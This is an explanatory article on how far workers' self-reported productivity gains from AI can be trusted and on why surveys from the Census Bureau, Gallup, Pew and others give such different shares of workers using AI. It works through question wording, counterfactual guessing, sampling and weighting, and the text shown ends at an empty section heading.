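# Self-reported AI productivity gains among workers, and why they are hard to verify

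## What does it mean when a worker reports a productivity gain from AI?

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, software that writes, summarises and programs has spread quickly through ordinary jobs. Much of what the public knows about its effect comes from workers' self-reports, which are their own statements about their behaviour or results, without outside measurement. The following two figures come from such reports, not from timed work. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of American workers said they had used artificial intelligence (AI) for at least one of eleven job tasks. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the time that workers report saving at about 2.2% of all hours worked in the second quarter of 2026.

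Many people rely on such answers anyway, often because they have little else. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) gave engineers at the bank BNY Mellon a questionnaire because they could not reliably get direct data on how everyone used an AI coding assistant. Economists put reported hours into models of national growth. Governments want the data too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market (Goldschlag, 2026, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wants AI companies to survey their staff carefully as one way of tracking how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

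### Productivity and its stand-ins

The kind of productivity that matters for wages and living standards is labour productivity, or output per hour. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American figures, defines it in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, as real output (the quantity of goods and services produced) divided by the hours worked to produce it. Those hours include coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid holidays. So if a worker finishes the same work early and rests until five o'clock, her productivity by this definition has not changed, because her output and hours are the same.

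Surveys rarely ask for output per hour, which most salaried workers would struggle to state. Some ask for a general impression. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that in May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, but this answer doesn't quantify the effect. Other surveys ask about the speed of a task. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked practitioners to estimate how long an eight-hour task now takes them. Common answers were six, four and two hours, and about 95% of respondents perceived a gain. The Census Bureau asked about the whole week, having people who used AI last week estimate how many additional hours they would have needed to finish their work without it.

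An invented example shows how much these can differ. Dana, an analyst, spends every Thursday on a client report that takes her the full eight-hour day without AI. This Thursday, an AI tool helps her draft it in four hours, and she spends another hour correcting mistakes she would not have made herself. She spends the remaining three hours on a pleasant but unimportant interactive chart for an internal meeting. The chart would have taken her nine hours without AI, so she would never have started it.

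| Question | Dana's honest answer |
|---|---|
| Does AI make you more productive? | Yes, very much |
| How much faster is drafting? | Twice as fast, or 1.6 times counting the corrections |
| How many hours did AI save on the report? | Three |
| How many more hours would Thursday's work have taken without AI? | Nine (17 hours of work in an eight-hour day) |
| What did you produce in your eight hours? | The same report as always, and a chart nobody needed |

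Only the last row shows output per hour, and it has barely changed. "Three" and "nine" are both reasonable answers to a question about hours saved, but they fall in different brackets on the Census Bureau's scale, "three to four hours" and "more than four". METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs like the chart, which people take on only because they require so little effort with AI. The hour of corrections is also realistic. In a European Central Bank survey of workers in June 2026, extra time spent on review was the main reason AI users gave for not producing more, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026).

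Among the BNY Mellon engineers whom Chen and colleagues surveyed, satisfaction with the coding assistant was only weakly related to reported time savings. 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool, while around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so either answer accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Over a hundred engineers reported saving more than two hours a week but were neutral or unhappy about the tool.

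Workers who report saving time with AI do not necessarily report producing more. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and asked separately how AI had changed the hours their tasks took and the volume they produced, with 100 representing the volume before AI. Recent users reported a 3.8% cut in working time, but the correlation between time saved and extra output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took much of the gain as rest during working hours. That may be right, but both measures are self-reported, and noise in either would pull the correlation towards zero even if a real link existed. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, a share high enough to raise doubts about how well respondents could judge it.

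### The week that nobody observed

A worker who says "AI saved me three hours" is comparing how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI. The second figure is a counterfactual, so no one can observe it. Dana can check her calendar to see how long Thursday's report took, but she has no record of how long the same report would have taken without AI. Her reports from earlier Thursdays are a rough guide at best, because they covered other questions and she was less experienced when she wrote them.

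Goldschlag points out that the longer a business has used AI, the harder it becomes to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else the business changed in that time. A worker's memory probably becomes a less reliable guide to AI's effect over time for the same reason.

Without AI, workers would not simply have done the same work more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long software engineers would have needed to produce their recent code without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

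Some evidence suggests that people construct their answers on the spot. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked in several different wordings about the value of their work with and without AI. Two of the questions were designed to have roughly reciprocal answers, so a person who would need twice as long without AI should also say that half the value would remain. The answers did not match well, as they would have if respondents had been reading figures from a record.

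### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A survey can still be right on average when every single answer in it is wrong. It depends on the kind of error. Each answer can be broken down like this:

reported saving = true saving + bias + random error

Random error scatters guesses in both directions. One worker guesses an hour too high and another an hour too low, so across many respondents the mistakes largely cancel. If individual guesses typically miss by two hours, the average of 100 independent guesses typically misses by about 0.2 hours, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. Bias shifts everyone's guesses in the same direction. If respondents tend to add an hour, the average is an hour too high whether the survey has 100 people or 10,000, though the larger survey makes that wrong average look more precise.

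A poll's margin of error measures the error that comes from chance in choosing respondents. Suh and Oh report a margin of plus or minus 1.32 percentage points, which would be no wider if all Korean workers tended to overestimate their gains. Gallup warns in its survey notes that question wording can also introduce error or bias.

A survey's wording can turn random error into bias. The lowest answer the BNY Mellon engineers could choose was "No time savings", so those whom the assistant had slowed down could not report it, and low guesses could not go below zero to offset high ones. The Census Bureau let respondents report a slowdown, and 3% of recent users did. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, also counted hours as negative when a tool had slowed its user down.

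### Surveys, trials and records

Surveys are cheap and quick, and they reach occupations that no experiment has studied. They are also the only practical way to learn some things, such as whether a worker spent the saved hour resting. But besides relying on guesswork, they are prone to selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. METR got replies from roughly 2% of the people it emailed, and people who answer a long questionnaire about AI may well be keener on it than those who don't. The company in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* tried to avoid this problem by explicitly inviting sceptics, but only 15.8% of its employees responded.

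A randomised trial estimates how long work would have taken without AI, so workers don't have to guess. Chance decides which workers or tasks get AI, so the groups with and without it are otherwise alike on average and can be compared. In one trial, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), half of 6,000 office workers received an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software for six months. Access to the tool cut time on email by 1.4 hours a week, and the cut was three hours among workers who used it.

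Trials are expensive, though, and the tools they test are soon overtaken by newer ones. Selection effects can also bias their results. If the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI stay out of a trial, its result will be too low. In a February 2026 update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported that selection had grown worse, mainly because developers had come to expect so much from AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

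The remaining source is records of output, hours and pay that employers and governments keep for their own purposes. These records don't depend on workers' memory or their wish to look good, but they seldom show who used AI. Goldschlag notes that the two large federal surveys researchers most often use to follow jobs and wages contain no questions about AI either, so researchers group workers by how exposed their occupation seems to be to AI and compare the groups. Identifying what caused a productivity gain is even harder. BLS explains that official figures for output per hour reflect the joint effect of many influences, including new technology, capital investment and how fully businesses use their capacity. A rise in the national figure could come from AI or from something else.

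### Tasks, workers, firms and economies

Even an accurate figure is ambiguous unless we know whether it measures the gain to a task, a worker or a firm. Dana drafts twice as fast, which is a gain to a task. Her report takes one of her five workdays, and she saved three hours on it, so her gain as a worker is 7.5% across a 40-hour week, provided she uses the time well. Her firm still sells one report, so it gains only if it gives her other worthwhile work to do in the time she saved, or needs fewer analysts.

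Firms also depend on collaboration, which one person's AI tool may not speed up. In the trial of 6,000 workers, people spent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. This helps to explain how workers can report gains while executives see none. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten said AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Conversely, a firm may become more productive by automating a task completely and dismissing the people who did it, but the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) points out that a survey of workers cannot pick up that gain.

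Researchers estimate the gain for a whole economy by multiplying the gain per worker or per task by the share of workers or tasks it applies to. Suh and Oh's 3.8% applies to the 37.4% of Korean workers who had used AI in the previous week, which works out at about 1.4% across the workforce. Other estimates start from tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the average gain on such a task (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%) to get a gain of about 20% over ten years. This method assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed. Any error in the starting figure also carries through to the result, so if the true gain per task were half as large, the national gain would be halved too.

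Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research also depend on the level measured. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that for a researcher who used to spend half the working day on code, this would multiply total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if nothing else got faster. AI progress also depends on computing power, and after roughly allowing for that, Kwa estimates that research as a whole moves about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. By Kwa's estimates, that can be true even if each researcher gets more than twice as much done.

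## How many American workers use AI at work, and why do surveys disagree?

Any estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy depends on how many workers use it. Published estimates of the share of American workers who use AI at work range from about a fifth to more than half, and most of them come from five surveys.

The Census Bureau's 55% comes from its March 2026 Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which had 6,277 employed respondents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Gallup asks employees every quarter how often they use AI in their role. In February 2026, half said they used it at least a few times a year (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), and in August 53% did (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*).

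The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which also produced the estimate that AI saves 2.2% of working hours, asks about generative AI, meaning software that creates text, images, audio or video on request. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% use at work in May 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 39.2% for use in the past week. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives 40.5% for a newer wave, from August 2026.

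The lowest figure, 21%, comes from Pew Research Center's *Experiences with AI in the workplace* (2025). Five months later, Pew asked a different question and got 38% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives a range because Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked about ten work tasks separately.

| Survey | Date | Workers surveyed | What counts as use | Period asked about | Share |
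|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | 13–30 March 2026 | 6,277 adults | Has used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks | None given | 55% |
| Kemp (Gallup) | 4–19 February 2026 | 23,717 adults | Uses AI in their role | A few times a year or more | 50% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Adults | Uses AI in their role | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| Bick and colleagues (RPS) | May 2026 | About 3,500, aged 18–64 | Uses generative AI for their job | None given | 45% |
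| The FRED Blog (RPS) | Second quarter of 2026 | As above | Used generative AI for work | Last week | 39.2% |
| Harvard University (RPS) | August 2026 | Aged 18–64 | Uses generative AI for work | None given | 40.5% |
| Pew Research Center | 2–8 September 2025 | 5,010 adults | At least "some" of their work is done with AI | Present job | 21% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February 2026 | 3,038 adults | Ever uses chatbots for tasks at work | None given | 38% |
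| Epoch AI | 10–19 July 2026 | 1,106 adults | Uses AI for a given task | Present job | 25–57% of those who do the task |

### A few times a year, or last week?

The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) explains that Gallup offers seven answers, from "daily" to "never". The 50% figure combines the top four, so an employee who asked a chatbot to edit a few letters last spring counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. In the same survey, only 28% used AI a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily.

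The Census Bureau's bar is lower still, since any past use for one of the eleven tasks is enough. But the Bureau also asked these users about the previous week. 24% of them had used AI every day, another 46% on at least one day, and 30% not at all. Those are shares of users, so a comparison with other surveys requires multiplying them by 55%:

used AI last week: 0.55 × (0.24 + 0.46) = 0.385, or about 39% of workers

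used AI every day last week: 0.55 × 0.24 = 0.132, or about 13% of workers

The first result is almost the same as the RPS figure for past-week use, and the second matches Gallup's figure for daily use in early 2026. The ten-point gap between the Census and RPS headlines therefore comes almost entirely from people who were counted as users but did not use AI that week. They make up 16.5% of workers in the Census survey (55 minus 38.5) and about 6% in the RPS (45 minus 39.2). One would expect this from the wording, because somebody who tried a chatbot at work last year and gave up on it can truthfully say she has used AI on the job, but would probably answer no to the RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

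Gallup's numbers are also consistent with this. Past-week use should fall between Gallup's share of frequent users and its share of all users, because a worker who uses AI on two days a month, in different weeks, has about an even chance of having used it in any particular week. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports those shares as 30% and 52% for the second quarter of 2026, and 39% lies between them.

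The figures probably agree a little more closely than they should, given the differences between the surveys. Someone who used AI "every day last week" may not use it "daily", because that week may have been unusually busy. The Census Bureau also used a broader definition of AI than the RPS, which should have raised its figure, so something else may have lowered it by a similar amount.

### How much of the work?

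Pew asked a different kind of question from the other surveys, which may explain why its 21% looks like the outlier. It asked employed adults "how much of your work is done with AI?", and 2% said most of it, 19% some, 27% not much and 38% none. Another 3% were unsure, and 12% were not asked because they had heard nothing about AI in the workplace. The 21% counts only those who said "most" or "some", not those who said "not much".

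Including these occasional users raises Pew's figure to 48%. *AI Use at Work Rises*, by Kemp, reports that Gallup had found 45% a few weeks earlier in a survey of 23,068 employees. Pew's 21% is also close to the 23% in that Gallup survey who used AI at least a few times a week. The two organisations thus found similar levels of AI use in late summer 2025 but used different thresholds for their headline figures.

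Pew's figure nearly doubled in five months, to 38% in February 2026, but Pew had changed its question, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gallup's total rose only from 45% to 50% over roughly the same time. Pew's new question asked whether people ever use chatbots for tasks at work, and a worker who does "not much" of her work with AI can easily say yes to that. The new question is narrower in one respect, because it leaves out AI tools that are not chatbots.

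In June 2025, a Census Bureau survey found that 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Comparing this with the 55% from March 2026 would misleadingly suggest a slight decline, because the June figure covers a whole household's use for any purpose, including school and private life, while the March figure covers a single worker's use on the job. Only 20.9% of adults in June 2025 reported household use of AI as an assistant for work projects.

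Epoch AI's earlier survey can be misread in a similar way. *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has "half of employed AI users now use it for work" in its title. This means that half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. About half of all adults in the survey had used AI in the past week, so the result implies that at least roughly a quarter of workers used AI substantially for work. It doesn't give the total share who used AI at work, because people who mainly used it privately may also have used it at work occasionally.

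### What counts as AI?

The U.S. Census Bureau defined AI for respondents as computer systems' ability to perform tasks associated with human intelligence, such as learning and reasoning. Its examples included machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. By that definition, a doctor who dictates notes to speech software uses AI at work, and could have done so long before ChatGPT. The RPS gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, so the same doctor would probably answer that they don't use AI at work.

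Respondents may also use generative AI without noticing. An email program that suggests the end of a sentence may run on the same technology as ChatGPT, but few people would think of it when answering a survey. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

Asking about a list of tasks tends to produce a higher total than asking a single question. The Census Bureau asked about eleven tasks. The most common was searching for information or technical help, which 37% of workers used AI to do, while 32% used it for writing and 32% for generating ideas. The total who used AI for at least one task reached 55% because different people said yes to different items. A list can remind people who don't think of themselves as AI users that they have used AI, and in that case the higher figure is more accurate.

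But a list also gives respondents eleven chances to say yes by mistake. If each non-user had a 1% chance of wrongly ticking any given item, and these slips were independent, about 10% of non-users (1 − 0.99¹¹) would tick at least one and be counted as users. Nobody has measured the rate of such slips in this survey, but respondents could misunderstand some of the items. EconoTimes points out that the questionnaire did not define "medical care", so a respondent who had asked a chatbot about her own back pain might have ticked it.

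### Who answers

The surveys also find their respondents in different ways. Gallup, Pew and Ipsos use probability panels, meaning they invite people at random, for example by drawing addresses. The Census Bureau draws from a national file of almost 148 million household addresses, according to its *Source and Accuracy Statement*. The RPS uses a commercial panel from the survey company Qualtrics, made up of roughly 15 million people who signed up online. They receive about $1.65 to $2.75 for each survey they complete, which is 30% to 50% of its $5.50 cost.

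Such a panel is not a random sample of the population. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, describes how the economists behind the RPS correct for this. Qualtrics sends invitations so that the sample resembles the adult population in gender, age, race, education, income and region, among other things. Respondents must promise to give their best answers, and Qualtrics drops anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time. Its staff then remove responses that look suspicious, usually about 10%. Each wave has about 5,000 respondents, including those without a job.

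The economists then weight the responses so that the sample matches the population. In 2024, people with no more than a high school education made up 32.9% of the RPS sample but 37.1% of the population in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's main survey of employment. Giving each of these respondents a weight of about 1.13 closes this gap but can create a new one for age or income. So the economists use raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. For the 2024 waves, they matched 48 sets of characteristics, including occupation and employment.

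Weighting can correct only for measured traits. People who take paid surveys online may be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age, education and occupation, which would make the RPS figure too high. Bick and colleagues acknowledge this risk but have evidence that it is modest. The RPS agrees closely with government surveys on earnings, industry and working from home, which its sampling did not target. Its figures for ChatGPT use are also close to those from a survey that recruited people by address and included people without internet access. The match with the Census Bureau's past-week figure also suggests that any bias is modest.

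Probability panels have their own weakness because most people decline to take part. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 87% of the panel members approached completed the questionnaire, but the response rate falls to 3% when people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out are included. The Census survey had a weighted response rate of 10.4%. Neither figure proves that the results are wrong. The Census questionnaire covered housing, health and other topics as well as AI, so interest in AI was probably not a major reason for taking part.

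The RPS leaves out everyone over 64, but this probably makes little difference to its figure. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, but most people of that age do not work. If one worker in fifteen were over 64, and these workers were half as likely to use AI as the rest, including them would lower the RPS figure from 45% to 43.5%.

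### A question asked too early

Until August 2025, the RPS first asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and only those who said yes were asked whether they used it. In that month's wave, Bick and colleagues tested this order by randomly assigning respondents to either the old sequence or a new one. The new sequence asked straight away whether they used generative AI, and those who did not could then give as a reason that they had never heard of it.

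In the group with the old sequence, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the other group. Apart from sampling error, the 8.8-point difference must come from the order of the questions.

Among people who had heard of generative AI, the share who used it was similar in both groups, so the old sequence had screened out both users and non-users. If about six in ten people who know of the technology use it, an 8.8-point increase in awareness adds about 5.3 points to the share who use it.

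The economists suggest that some people who use generative AI denied having heard of it because they guessed that a "no" would spare them further questions. This is plausible for people who earn a small fixed sum per survey, but the experiment did not test the motive. Some respondents may not have connected the term "generative AI" with the chatbot they use, although the RPS gives examples.

Bick and colleagues then gave more weight to users in their 2024 waves, which raised the reported rates of use by about 5 to 6 points, as much as Gallup's total rose between August 2025 and February 2026. The revision assumes that the old sequence missed as many users in 2024 as in 2025. As support, they cite the share who said they had heard of generative AI, which hardly changed from August 2024 (79.4%) to a year later (79.6%).

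This stability can also be evidence against the assumption. Pew found that the share of workers who had heard nothing about AI in the workplace fell from 17% to 12% between October 2024 and September 2025. If awareness really was lower in 2024, fewer respondents were hiding their awareness, so the correction for that year is somewhat too large and growth since then would be faster than the revised series suggests.

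Pew's 2025 survey of workers had a similar filter, so the 12% of workers who said they had heard nothing may include some AI users. In 2026, Pew dropped the filter from its chatbot question and now asks everyone.

### Is use still growing?

Every series has risen over two years. Past-week use at work in the RPS rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's total rose from 40% in the second quarter of 2025 to 53% in August 2026, and daily use doubled from 8% to 16%.

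The latest RPS wave breaks the pattern. The share of workers who use generative AI for work fell from 45% in May 2026 to 40.5% in August, and Harvard University's tracker does not explain why. With about 3,500 workers in each wave, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.3 points, or somewhat more after weighting, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But it is hard to believe that a tenth of users stopped using AI for work within three months while Gallup's figure rose from 52% to 53%. Use for any purpose fell only from 62% to 60.8% in the RPS. A change in who answered the survey is at least as plausible as a real decline, and another wave or two should show which explanation is right.

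### Counting firms instead of workers

Surveys of businesses give much lower figures. In a Census Bureau survey, about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while in the RPS, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can disagree and both be right, because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital. If a town has nine shops with five employees each and a hospital with 500, and only the hospital adopts AI, then 10% of the town's employers have adopted it, but the hospital employs 92% of the workers. Workers also use AI tools that their employer never adopted, sometimes without telling anyone.

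Gallup's question about organisations is easy to misread for this reason. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. Elsewhere on the same page, Gallup reports this as 49% of organisations, but the share of organisations is a different quantity and probably much smaller.

### Widespread but shallow

A worker counts as a user whether AI helps with one task or all of them. To find out which tasks AI helps with, Bick and colleagues used four RPS waves from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 workers. They asked for each respondent's occupation and looked up its ten most important tasks in O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the U.S. Department of Labor. Respondents ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and AI users marked those that generative AI regularly helped them with.

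Use was "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. The rate ranged from 5.3% among animal caretakers to 87.3% among computer and information research scientists. But fewer than 3% of individual tasks had a rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. Almost four in ten workers who did the top-ranked task, reading documents to gather technical information, did not use AI for it.

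High rates for occupations and low rates for tasks are compatible because colleagues use AI for different things. In an occupation with five tasks, if each worker had a 35% chance of using AI for each task, independently of the others, 88% of workers (1 − 0.65⁵) would use it for at least one. In reality the chances are not independent. Some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same economists. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that workers may use it more widely as they gain experience.

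Epoch AI's results for July 2026 are broadly similar. Among workers who did each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. It was 39% for reading work documents, compared with 61.3% in the RPS for reading documents to gather technical information. The RPS asked only people in occupations where that task is among the ten most important, while Epoch AI's version covers anyone who reads documents at work. Epoch AI also asked how much of each task AI performed. The share reporting that AI did all or nearly all of the work was highest for designing systems or software, at only 10%.

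Bick and colleagues found that AI companies' records of conversations agree poorly with the RPS and with each other about which tasks people use AI for, with every correlation below 0.4. The logs show what someone typed but usually not their occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The category includes both a lawyer's request to polish a contract and a scientist's request to polish a paper. The logs also exclude people who don't use AI, so they can't show what share of workers use it.

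Workers used generative AI during about 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. If the 45% who used it worked as many hours as everyone else, they used it for 14% of their work time, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

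## How large are the gains that workers report?

Most people who use AI at work say it makes them more productive. Kemp reports that in Gallup's February 2026 survey, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, the same share as in May. Fewer than one in ten said it had a negative effect.

Gallup's 65% covers only employees who said their organisation had adopted AI, who were 41% of the total. That group includes people who rarely or never used AI themselves, and leaves out people who use ChatGPT on their own initiative at a firm that hasn't adopted AI. The 65% amounts to about 27% of all employees (0.65 × 0.41).

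The question also doesn't measure the size of the gains, which would require asking workers how many hours or minutes they save. Only 16% called the effect extremely positive, and only about one in ten strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation works.

### Extra hours without AI

Since November 2024, the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) has asked workers how many hours generative AI saves them. It first asks how many hours they worked last week and whether they used generative AI for their job. It then asks those who did to imagine having had no access to it that week, and to say how much longer they would have had to work to get the same amount done. The question repeats the hours they reported working. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) lists six possible answers: less than one hour, one, two,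 three, four, and more than four.

In November 2024, 933 users answered as follows, in percent:

| Used AI last week | One hour or less | Two hours | Three hours | Four hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one day | 44.4 | 24.5 | 19.6 | 11.5 |
| On several days, but not all | 29.7 | 34.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Every workday | 27.4 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| All of these users | 33.2 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

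Users of generative AI reported saving an average of 5.4% of their work hours. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) equates this to 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, counting non-users as zero, the average saving was 1.4%. Bick and colleagues divided the time each person reported saving by the hours that person had worked, so two hours count as 5% of a 40-hour week but 10% of a 20-hour one.

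The scale has no option for people who saved no time with AI or were slowed down by it, but this probably has little effect on the average. The Census Bureau's survey offers both options, and 13% of recent users chose one of them. If the same share of RPS users chose "less than one hour" because it was the closest answer available, and the economists count that answer as half an hour, the average is too high by about four minutes a week.

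The upper end of the scale may matter more. The answers in the table give an average of about 2.2 hours only if each person in the last column is counted as saving roughly four to five hours. A programmer who saved 15 hours with AI therefore raises the average hardly more than one who saved four. If a quarter of the people in the last column had really saved 12 hours, the average for all users would be about 2.6 hours instead of 2.2.

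Workers in occupations that use AI more also report saving more time. In November 2024, workers in computer and mathematical occupations, including non-users, spent nearly 12% of their work hours using generative AI and reported saving 2.5%. In personal services, such as cleaning and food preparation, the figures were 1.3% and 0.4%. Dror Poleg, who charts the survey's results by industry, finds that in the most recent quarters reported savings were 3% to 4% of hours in information, finance and professional services, and around 1% in hospitality and public administration.

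Partly accurate answers would produce this pattern, because AI can't save much time for people who hardly use it. But the same people report both how much they use AI and how much time it saves them, and someone who exaggerates one may well exaggerate the other. Enthusiasm for AI would also produce a similar pattern if it is more common in some occupations.

### More users, similar savings

According to the FRED Blog, the time workers report saving with AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026. In the series that Bick and colleagues publish, the 1.6% figure is from the first quarter of 2025, and the series starts one quarter earlier at 1.4%. The share fell once, in the third quarter of 2025, and barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

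Most of this growth comes from the number of users. The saving per user has hardly changed, as one can see by dividing the saving for all workers by the share who used generative AI in the previous week:

late 2024: 1.4% ÷ 0.27 = 5.2% of a user's hours

second quarter of 2026: 2.17% ÷ 0.392 = 5.5% of a user's hours

These figures are approximate because users may work longer or shorter weeks than other people. But the slides by Bick and colleagues give 5.6% for February to August 2025, so the result seems about right.

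This is surprising, because AI tools improved enormously over the same period. One possible explanation is that newcomers use AI less than the early adopters did and pull the average down, even as the early adopters save more. The scale could also hide growth at the top, since a worker whose saving rises from five hours to ten gives the same answer both times. Or people may answer "a couple of hours" whenever they find a tool useful, without calculating anything. We cannot tell from the published averages which explanation is right. In the first two cases, the gains for experienced users are growing faster than the reported average. In the third, we can learn little from the series about the size of the gain.

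Bick and colleagues have also revised their RPS figures, which affects comparisons between older and newer ones. They originally reported that in late 2024, 23% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. In October 2025, they raised this to 27% as part of the correction for the screening question described in the previous section. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) announced a public tracker, which they update each quarter.

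The revision raised the number of users but left the saving for all workers at 1.4%. The original figures were slightly inconsistent. Multiplying the 5.4% saving by the 21.7% of workers who had used AI in the survey week gives only 1.2%. Multiplying it by 26.5%, the share who used AI for their job whether or not they had used it that week, gives 1.4%. With the revised 27%, the discrepancy almost disappears.

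### The Census Bureau's answers

In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau put a similar question to workers who had used AI in the previous week. They make up about 39% of all workers. The Bureau published only the share who chose each answer, but one can estimate an average by assuming a typical number of hours for each bracket:

| Additional time needed without AI | Share of recent users | Assumed saving (hours) | Contribution to the average (hours) |
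|---|---|---|---|
| None, because AI had made the work take longer | 3% | −1 | −0.03 |
| None, because AI saved no time | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Less than one hour | 25% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| One to two hours | 31% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| More than four hours | 15% | 6 | 0.90 |
| Total | 99% | | About 2.0 |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. Two hours are 5% of a 40-hour week, and if 39% of workers save that much, the whole workforce saves about 1.9% of its hours. The RPS gives 2.2% for the first quarter of 2026. Almost half of the estimated total comes from the last bracket, for which six hours is a guess. Using five hours instead lowers the result for all workers to about 1.8%, and using eight raises it to 2.2%.

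The two surveys agree even though they recruited people differently. The RPS relies on a paid online panel, while the Census Bureau drew a sample of about 136,000 households, according to its *New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). Who happened to answer therefore probably doesn't explain the result. But both surveys ask people to imagine the same week without AI, so any bias in those guesses would affect both.

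In the Census Bureau's survey, 30% of recent users reported saving three hours or more, compared with about 41% in the 2025 waves of the RPS. The Bureau's broader definition of AI, which includes voice recognition, may explain part of the gap. The Bureau also treats the survey as experimental. In its *OMB Information Collection Request*, written for the White House budget office, which must approve federal questionnaires, the Bureau said it planned no tests of its procedures or methods for the surveys covered by that request.

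Workers in other countries report somewhat smaller savings. Korean users in Suh and Oh's survey reported savings of 3.8%. Danish workers reported 3%, according to a study cited in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*.

### Per week or per task?

Some news coverage made the Census results look much larger than they are. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported that AI cuts the time workers need "to complete a given assignment" by one to two hours for about a third of users, and that 15% save "three hours per task". The Census Bureau had asked how many more hours people would have needed to finish their work for the week without AI.

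The difference between total time saved and time saved per task is large for anyone who uses AI often. Suppose a worker used AI for ten tasks last week and saved 90 minutes in total. A reader of the CBS article would think she saved 90 minutes on each task, or 15 hours, which is ten times her actual gain.

The Bureau is partly to blame, because its headline said that about a third of recent users "completed tasks one to two hours faster", which is easy to read as a saving on each task. But CBS News also applied the result to all 55% of workers who use AI on the job, although the Bureau had asked only those who had used it in the previous week. It also left out the 13% who had saved nothing or lost time.

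### Half an hour, whatever the task

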